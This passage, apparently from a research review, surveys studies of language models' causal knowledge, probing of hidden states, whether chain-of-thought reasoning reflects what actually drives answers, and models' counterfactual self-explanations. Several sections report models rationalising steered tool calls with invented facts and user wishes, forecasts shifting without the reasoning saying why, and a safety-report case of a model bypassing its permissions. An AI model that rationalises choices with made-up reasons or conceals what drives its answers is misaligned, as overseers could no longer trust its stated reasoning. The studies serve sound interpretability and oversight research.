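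The probability of the answer word is a poor guide to whether a model has answered a direct question about causes correctly. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another, using six published causal graphs. The models wrongly called 40% of indirect relations direct (for example, exposure to a virus leads to a positive test only through infection), and they accepted 36% of relations stated backwards. The probability of the chosen answer was often close to 1 whether it was right or wrong. Agreement across five styles of prompt, or across several models, tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better, though the advantage wasn't statistically significant. Asking in several ways is therefore a sensible precaution, but the answers could still agree and be wrong.

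## What does a model's behaviour reveal about its causal knowledge?

A model that consistently chooses actions that achieve its goal must have some information about their effects, even if nobody has asked it a causal question. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent the storm. An agent that had learned only the correlation might push the needle, whereas one that brings its boat into harbour when the needle falls is treating it as a sign of the storm and not as a cause. A model's choices are therefore an implicit measure of its causal knowledge, as are the probabilities it assigns to continuations.

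A single choice is hard to interpret because it depends on both what the agent wants and what it expects. A sailor who stays out may expect calm weather or enjoy storms. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind avoid this problem by assuming we know the agent's goal. They show that the choices of a sufficiently competent agent then determine a model of its environment.

### Adapting to a changed environment

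*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. Somebody then changes the environment by fixing a variable, by shifting or flipping its values, or by picking one of several such changes at random. The agent knows what the change was but can't practise under the new conditions. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

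They prove that if an agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices are enough to work out the causal graph of all the variables that influence the payoff, along with their probabilities. The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as a diagnosis doesn't affect the disease, and that no single decision is best in every environment. It also excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable whose changes happen to have no effect on the expected payoff.

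In a small example of the recovery, a doctor can treat a patient or wait. Treating has utility +1 if the patient has a disease and −1 if not, and waiting has utility 0. We want to use her choices to learn p = P(disease | do(vaccine)), which is how common the disease would be if everyone had a vaccine.

1. We ask what she would do if everyone had the vaccine. Suppose she would wait.
2. We find a change after which she would do the opposite. If everyone had the disease, she would treat.
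3. We mix the two changes. Everyone gets the vaccine with probability q and the disease with probability 1 − q, and she knows q but not which happened.
4. We raise q from 0 until she switches from treating to waiting. At that point the two options have the same expected payoff, so q(2p − 1) + (1 − q) = 0, which gives p = 1 − 1/(2q).
5. We repeat the procedure for the case in which nobody has the vaccine.

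If she switches at q = 0.625 in the first case, p is 0.2. If she switches at 0.833 in the second, the disease rate without the vaccine is 0.4. The rates differ, so the vaccine affects the disease. She has never told us either rate or said that the vaccine works.

Real agents are rarely optimal. If the agent's expected payoff is always within δ of the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ for small δ, and the recovered graph may miss some weak causal arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally after these changes.

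The theorem is consistent with Bareinboim and colleagues' proof that observations almost never determine the effects of interventions. An agent that learned only from passive observations usually couldn't work out the causal structure, so it couldn't adapt this well. The recovered model also stops at the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, so even perfect adaptation of this kind wouldn't show that an agent can answer counterfactual questions.

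### Recovering probabilities from either-or goals

Robots and software agents change their environments, so the first theorem doesn't cover them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act repeatedly. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that it has at least two actions to choose from. It also assumes that the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes. These probabilities describe the effects of the agent's own actions.

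A goal in this setting is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose that a robot stands in front of a stiff door and we want to recover the probability that a push opens it.

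1. We choose a number of attempts, say ten, and a threshold k.
2. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can push first, and then the door must open on at most k of ten further attempts. Or it can step back first, and then the door must open on more than k of them. Between attempts it returns to the closed door.
3. We record only its first action, which commits it to one of the two.
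4. We raise k until the first action changes from stepping back to pushing, and call that value k*.
5. We estimate the probability as (k* − ½)/10.

If each push really opens the door with probability 0.7, the chance of more than six openings in ten is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 7, and the estimate is 0.65. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment. The error in each probability P is at most

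√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Ten attempts require goals of depth 21, so for a perfect agent and P = 0.7 the error bound is 0.145. With 1,000 attempts it falls to about 0.015. For an agent with only half the best possible chance of success, the bound at depth 21 is 0.205, and it also shrinks as the goals get longer. An agent that maintains half the best possible chance of success on very long goals must therefore have accurate information about its environment. But it needn't know much about rare events, because the error can be large relative to a small probability.

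Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even its optimal choices can't be used to narrow down how likely its actions are to work. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not that action's probability of success.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure seems to tolerate some incompetence, since the error fell even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals. However, the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment tests whether the procedure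 can recover such a model, not whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

### Competence and belief

Both theorems are about competent agents, so neither lets us infer from an agent's failure that it doesn't know how its environment works. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have learned this but plan badly, in which case a probe might find knowledge that its choices don't show. It would also be hard to establish that a particular language model is competent enough for the theorems to apply, since they require performance guarantees across a large set of changes or goals.

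The procedures also recover the true dynamics of the environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. If its choices are nearly the best possible in the real environment, the recovered probabilities must be nearly correct. Older theorems in decision theory instead fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues object that this can attribute a model of the world even to an agent that chooses at random, which doesn't need one.

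Their own procedure can recover an agent's beliefs if we assume instead that its choices are nearly the best possible according to its own model. The agents in their experiment were designed to choose this way. The error for the least experienced agents stayed at about 0.155 even with goals of depth 600, probably because the procedure was by then accurately recovering a mistaken model.

Neither theorem shows how the agent stores the information. In principle, an agent could meet the conditions of both with an enormous table that lists the right action for every situation and goal. We could calculate the dynamics from the table, but no single part of the agent would represent them.

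The agents in the second theorem also need less causal knowledge than those in the first. Suppose a room's temperature and its thermometer reading change in the same time step. An agent pursuing goals in that room can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but an agent that has to cope with somebody tampering with the thermometer needs to know.

### A key, a door and a blocked path

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared a language model's choices with both its hidden states and its stated answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moved one cell at a time through a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model held the key, but none of its earlier moves. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

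The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. Probes used the hidden states at the last three tokens of the prompt, and again at the last three tokens of the model's reasoning, to predict its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also asked the model questions such as whether the cell to its right was a wall. They didn't use its answers to calculate the gap, because answering a question may draw on information that the model didn't use in its original decision.

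The gap also requires a value for each state. Okcu and colleagues inferred these values from the model's moves with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that make the chosen moves lead to highly valued states. If q(s) is the probability that the probes give to state s, and g(s, a) is the value of the state that move a leads to from s, then the expected value of the move is the sum of q(s)g(s, a) over all states. The belief–action gap is

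R = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the move chosen).

In the worked example, the model moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, a difference of 1.48. With exact information about its position, the model could achieve an expected value of 5.34, so its uncertainty lowers the expected value by another 1.39.

| Average | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
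|---|---|---|
| Gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Gap, states absent from the probes' training | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Cost of uncertainty, all decisions | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief, all decisions | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. On new states, the probes' best guess was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't improve the model's moves by making its estimate of its position more precise.

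The fall in the gap is harder to interpret because the researchers forced the model to make the "before" move without reasoning. They also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, using only the moves from that condition. The fitted values predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Moves tend to look more consistent with values that describe them better, so part of the fall may reflect the better fit.

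They also fitted values to the best possible moves instead of the model's own. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, this raised prediction accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They take this as a sign that the hidden states contain a clearer ranking of good moves than the model's behaviour shows. But the best moves follow a simple pattern, and a classifier usually learns a simple pattern more easily than an erratic one.

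Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the model had tried to walk into a wall. When they asked, it correctly reported in all three cases that the direction was blocked. These cases show that a model can choose badly even though it can state the fact that would have prevented the mistake, but they were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

On another 15 states, the model answered every question about neighbouring walls correctly, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the direction. This is the reverse of the probe–answer gap that Ding and Zhang describe. A researcher who used only the probes would have underestimated what the model could report.

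The study measures knowledge of the current state more than knowledge of causes. Some of its questions ask what would happen after a move, but the paper reports accuracies only for questions about the current state. The gap calculation also uses the true rules of the grid to determine where each move leads. If the model mispredicted the effect of a move, the calculation would count this as inconsistency between belief and action rather than as a mistaken causal belief. To separate the two, the researchers would need to estimate the model's own predictions about its moves and use those in the formula.

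### Settling on a move

For 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points and made it choose a move. They defined commitment as the point after which its preferred move never changed. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, in line with other evidence that reasoning models settle on answers early. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before committing. When it later stated its decision clearly in the text, it did so a median of 523 tokens after commitment.

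We can identify this point only from the complete reasoning, because even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference changed again in 8.9% of cases.

The model's reports about the grid had little to do with these changes. They were 82.8% accurate before commitment and 83.0% accurate afterwards. In the decisions for which the researchers had reports, the model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of six reports about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. This isn't surprising, because the grid was in the prompt throughout and did not change. The model still had to plan a route, and it could revise its plan without learning anything new about its surroundings.

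Changing the text of the reasoning strongly affected which move the model chose. When the researchers attached part of the reasoning from one decision to the prompt from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that fitted the prompt. Adding one sentence to say that the second-choice move was correct usually made the model switch to that move. This happened in 62.5% of cases even when the model had been at least 95% sure of the move it would otherwise have made.

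Editing the hidden states at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning did much less. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the entire hidden states at one layer with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues contrast this weak control with how well a classifier could read the same hidden states. But the classifier predicted how decided the model was, not which move it preferred, so we wouldn't expect its success to carry over to controlling the model's choice of move. The model could also still use its hidden states from the earlier reasoning, which continued to favour the original move. The researchers had no edit known to work in this model for comparison, and they say the results don't show that the model leaves the information unused.

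### One number behind sixteen answers

The gap is meaningful only if "belief" is a useful description of the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test this using only the model's behaviour. If a model acts as though it has a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, that one number should predict its answers to many different questions about the patient.

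Nine models answered 16 prompts about each of 1,500 cases, 500 in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome. The last task comes closest to a causal question, because it concerns the effect of an intervention. In three of the prompts, the models had to judge how likely something was. In the other 13, they had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

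Smolin and Wilder first estimated how each answer depends on the hidden number. Then, on new cases, they inferred the number from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. A single number could encode any pattern of behaviour, so they allowed only relationships in which a stronger belief always makes the corresponding decision more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

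For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking these models directly is therefore a good way to measure whatever guides their decisions on such problems. This worked considerably less well for weaker models.

The researchers also presented the same decision in three ways. They told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least one third, told it that missing a case was twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or offered it a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. A model that put the probability at 40% should screen under the first two and accept the bet, which is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording and were often higher for the bet. The wording had little effect on the strongest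 models' thresholds.

Smolin and Wilder don't claim to show that language models really have beliefs, or that any particular hidden state corresponds to the number they infer. The models made their decisions by answering multiple-choice questions about imagined choices, which is a much easier test of consistency than finding a route through a grid. This may partly explain why their results look much more orderly than those of Okcu and colleagues, who also tested only one fairly small model.

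Every prompt also asked the model to reason before it answered. A strong model could estimate a probability in its reasoning and then apply the rule in the prompt, so some of the consistency may come from the written text. To measure the effect of the reasoning, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's answers were usually easier to predict from other answers that followed the same reasoning, although answers that followed different reasoning still helped. The probability that guides a model's choices therefore depends on both its training and what it has just written.

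## Does step-by-step reasoning report what the model has already settled?

Step-by-step reasoning sometimes reports an answer the model has already settled, depending mostly on whether the model needs written steps to solve the problem. When it could answer without them, its hidden states often predict its final answer before it has written any reasoning. In multi-step arithmetic, the answer can be decoded from the hidden states only as the model writes the steps. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that aren't about causes.

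Suppose a model reasons before saying whether smoking causes lung cancer in the imaginary world where smoking prevents it. Its hidden states might already contain the correct answer, No, and the reasoning might bring it out when an immediate reply would have missed it. The reasoning might instead compute the No for the first time, or defend an answer, right or wrong, that the model had already chosen. A probe should give different results in each case.

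| Role of the reasoning | Before it | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings out a represented answer | Correct answer decodable | Still decodable | Decodable |
| Computes the answer | Near chance | Rises as the model writes the steps | Decodable |
| Defends a choice already made | Model's eventual answer decodable, even if wrong | Changes little | Decodable |

A probe applied after the reasoning can't distinguish the three possibilities because, as *Why2Speak* (2026) points out, hidden states at that point may contain information copied from the finished text. For a probe applied before the reasoning, the first and third possibilities imply the same result whenever the model's final answer is correct. It therefore matters whether researchers train the probe to predict the correct answer or the model's own answer.

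### Arithmetic worked out on the page

The best evidence that models compute answers as they write out the steps comes from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with worked examples that showed each step. They trained linear probes at every layer and token position to predict the correct values of A and B. The sums in the test problems never appeared in the probes' training data.

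Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probe got A right 18% of the time and B 51% of the time. During the reasoning, both figures rose to at least 97%. Five of the nine models had the same early score for A, 17.8%, so the probes were probably choosing the most common digit. When the problem directly stated that B = 2, a probe could read B perfectly from the start.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that models haven't derived an answer when they first read the problem. This seems right for A, which takes two steps to work out, but too strong for B, which takes one, because early probes predicted B correctly between 29% and 67% of the time, depending on the model.

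They also copied hidden states from a run on a different problem. Copying these into the last steps of the reasoning often changed Qwen's final answer to the other problem's answer, but copying them into the original problem statement had little effect. However, they kept the written steps fixed, so the model could still read a value from text such as "B = 5" even if its representation of the problem had changed. The result shows that the answer depends on the written steps, but it doesn't show what determined those steps.

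The probes' accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text, so they may have been detecting what the model was about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this with puzzles that have several possible answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance.

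In another test, with a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the candidate the model would mention next. Han and colleagues therefore don't claim that probes always decode the next candidate. Their result does mean that a candidate answer decoded halfway through the reasoning may not be one the model has settled on. It doesn't undermine the arithmetic finding, because a model has to work out a digit before it can reliably write it.

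### Choices that a probe can read in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last token before the reasoning to predict the model's final answer. Across five models, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. The model's accuracy on anachronisms stayed at about 87%.

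A model can still change an answer it reached early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Before the first word of reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both main models on both benchmarks. These predictions agreed with the probes' readings at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. One benchmark, BFCL, combines requests that don't match the available tools with straightforward requests that do. A probe could therefore do well on BFCL by recognising the kind of request, even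 if the model had not yet decided whether to call a tool.

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, they took the average difference between the hidden states that preceded a tool call and those that didn't. They subtracted this difference to suppress calls or added it to trigger them. The table shows how often the strongest edit reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 cases.

| Model and benchmark | Suppressing calls | Injecting calls |
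|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, with reasoning | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, without reasoning | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, with reasoning | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, without reasoning | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, with reasoning | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, with reasoning | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true/false task reversed none of the decisions. The edited models often invented reasons for their new choice. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool was for setting the volume. Without the edit, Qwen explained that it couldn't play the song, but with the edit, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. On When2Call, Qwen switched to calling a tool in 62 cases. Two other language models classified how its reasoning had changed and agreed on 58 of them. In 53 of those, they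 found that Qwen had invented facts or user wishes to support the call.

This is good evidence that a chain of thought can rationalise a choice imposed on the model. It is weaker evidence that the model had made its own choice before it started reasoning, because Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the edit throughout the reasoning as well as before it. The edit also reversed more of Qwen's decisions when the model reasoned than when it didn't. If the decision had been fixed in advance, reasoning should have made little difference, so the edit probably worked partly by changing the reasoning.

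Some choices also form late. In *Why2Speak*, which studies when a model should act and when it should abstain, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68 during the first three quarters of the reasoning, compared with 0.63 for a classifier that used only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probes reached 0.976. A model can also ignore its own reasoning without inventing anything. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the reasoning is often sound and takes the premises into account, but the model disregards it and gives the answer it had already settled on.

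### Forecasts that move while the reasoning stays put

If a chain of thought reports what drives an answer, removing an important piece of evidence should change both the reasoning and the answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events from articles in its prompt. In each of 1,303 tests, they removed one article and compared the model's stated probabilities and reasoning before and after.

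In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it usually does between two runs on the same prompt. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by word and character overlap, which can miss a small but important change in meaning. They also averaged each forecast over only three runs, so some of the shifts in probability may have been chance variation rather than an influence the reasoning could have reported.

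They then used a probe that predicts whether a forecast will prove correct. Its output moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84% of 1,792 cases, which included tests with fabricated articles, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. The probe, which Sarfati and colleagues call a lie detector, detects only a change in confidence. It can't identify which article caused the change or show that the model concealed anything. When they inserted a misleading article, the model usually adopted it and cited it. It adopted the article without mentioning it on only 12 of 489 questions.

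A separate test gives more direct evidence that the model settles its forecasts early. When a 32-billion-parameter version had to answer without reasoning, on 67% of the questions it gave the same answer it most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points and corrected 4% of the immediate answers that were wrong. Much of the task may be finding a likely answer in the articles. The smaller model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't.

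### One hidden state, moved into a run without reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, studied what information a model's hidden states contain during a chain of thought. They ran two models on 1,319 school arithmetic problems, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of a single token from the reasoning into the answer-only run for the same problem, at the last token of the prompt. From there, the model generated its response, which could include reasoning steps.

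| Problems answered correctly | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Answer only | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Answer only, with at least one of the patches tried | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all the problems that the models got wrong with reasoning. But the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers, or thousands of attempts for a typical problem. On average, a single patch succeeded between 18% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and layer. When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still produced the right answer. A fairer control would give random vectors as many attempts on each problem as the real hidden states had.

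The patches may also have restarted the reasoning instead of delivering a finished solution. After a patch, Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when it wrote only an answer. Hidden states from the first quarter of the reasoning worked better than those from the last quarter, and states taken from verbs worked better than those taken from the results of calculations. We would expect the opposite if the hidden states mainly stored the solution. Late states recovered more problems when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, so some of them probably contained the answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues show that a failed chain of thought often contains states from which the model can still succeed, but they don't show that the model had already solved the problem.

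### Which problems need the steps

These results are easier to reconcile if we ask whether the model could have answered without writing out its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on easy and hard questions. On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, probes could predict the final answer early in the reasoning, long before another language model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually. In DeepSeek-R1, their accuracy rose almost in step with that of the model reading the text.

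How early the answer becomes readable depends on the model as well as the question. In the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the answer to most MMLU questions was readable almost immediately. In a version with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may need written steps for a problem that a larger one can solve without them, so Kudo and colleagues' results may not hold for the strongest current models.

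Results also depend on the type of probe. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes, which read one position at a time, performed near chance, while probes that combine information from many positions succeeded. The low early scores in the arithmetic study therefore do not prove that the answer was absent. But Llama and Qwen solved few of Mehrafarin and colleagues' problems without written steps, so such models probably do not usually finish multi-step arithmetic before they start writing.

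A single chain of thought can also compute an answer and then continue after the answer is settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that models often consider several answers with high confidence before abruptly committing to one, after which further steps seem to have no effect on it. The model that Okcu and colleagues tested in a grid world similarly settled on its move about halfway through its reasoning.

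### Causal questions

Of these studies, only *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports results for causal questions. One of its 25 tasks is Causal Judgement, which asks whether a typical person would say that one thing in a short story caused another. Reasoning barely helped on this task. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 53% to 59% and lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 56% to 55%.

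The researchers patched hidden states from the reasoning into answer-only runs and sorted the states by whether they produced the correct answer. For Qwen on Causal Judgement questions, a linear probe separated the successful states from the failures only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.52). Yet accuracy rose to 86% when the researchers turned the hidden state at the end of the answer-only prompt towards a direction built from the same states.

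This result doesn't show that Qwen represented the correct answers before it reasoned, because they used the answer key to build a separate direction for each question. On a Yes/No question, that can amount to finding a state that makes the model answer Yes and using it when Yes is correct. The overall benefit across the 25 tasks disappeared when they averaged the directions within each task, and also when they predicted each question's direction from its prompt.

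Ding and Zhang used questions that stipulated causal relations, and they reported that worked examples of reasoning improved the stated answers. But their probe read the hidden states only before any reasoning, and it detected which direction the question asked about, not whether the correct answer was Yes or No. No published study appears to have tracked the answer to a causal or counterfactual question before, during and after the reasoning.

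Results from other tasks suggest that when a story states outright that smoking prevents cancer, the correct answer may be decodable before the model writes anything. They also suggest that in the catering problem, where the model must infer a hidden service fee to work out the cost of eleven trays, the answer should become decodable only as the model writes the steps. Researchers could test this by training one probe for the fee and another for the final bill, as Kudo and colleagues did for B and A.

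## Can models answer counterfactual questions about their own behaviour?

Models can learn to answer counterfactual questions about their own behaviour, but in most tests another model with the same information does about as well. The clearest exception concerns simple features of very short replies.

Suppose a prompt mentions that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model answers B. We can ask the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint, then delete the hint and run the model again. But a model usually chooses each word partly at random, and those random choices are background factors that a new run doesn't repeat, so the new run isn't exactly the same case. Researchers therefore compare how often the model gives an answer with and without the hint, which strictly speaking measures the effect of an intervention rather than a counterfactual.

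### Explanations as predictions

A model's explanation of its answer implies what it would have done in other cases. If the explanation for a heart disease prediction is the patient's age, we would expect a different answer for a much younger patient. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this idea into a standard called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and infers how the model would answer other questions. A good explanation lets the reader infer answers to new questions that match the model's actual answers.

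The reader might have guessed correctly without the explanation, so later studies such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) ask for a prediction both without it and with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

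One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. It measured how much a model's explanation of its answer to one case helped five predictors guess its answer to the other. Raising their accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of their errors, which counts as a gain of 33%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative. But between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

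Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, which the researchers attribute to privileged self-knowledge. Because the predictors had been wrong in roughly a third of cases without explanations, the advantage amounts to about one percentage point of accuracy. The other model had also never studied how the first one behaves, and an outsider who had might have explained it just as well.

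### Thirty responses to each edit

In real conversations, nobody knows beforehand which part of a prompt caused an odd reply. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system for finding the cause by experiment.

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
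3. Opus edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model applies the question to every response.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly claimed that the range ended at 9 in 26 of 30 responses (87%). When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57%. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters really did only reduced the error rate to 73%, and removing the surrounding code did not reduce it. Gemma had evidently relied on what "max" and "min" usually mean.

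Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the rest. The wide gap between these thresholds is sensible because, with 30 responses per version, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims were not obviously false, since Opus had selected each of those edits for testing.

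### Tools that name everything except the cause

The researchers then asked whether reading Gemma's hidden states helps predict the effect of an edit. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden states; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a hidden state in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into many features with short labels. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

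| Predictor's information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The results were similar for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for other numbers of tool calls.

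Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for three (0.6%). Vaguer clues were more common for true claims than for false ones (47% against 30%), but they added almost nothing to what Opus could learn from the transcript. The autoencoder also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

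In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions may have correctly reported information that could be decoded without showing what Gemma used.

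The causal link may still be present in hidden states in a form these tools don't reveal. The study also excluded steering and patching, because a predictor that could intervene would be running something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to the safety reports Anthropic publishes with its models. A finding that a model "viewed" bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without that view. They recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive when they rest on these tools.

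### Learning to predict the effect of an edit

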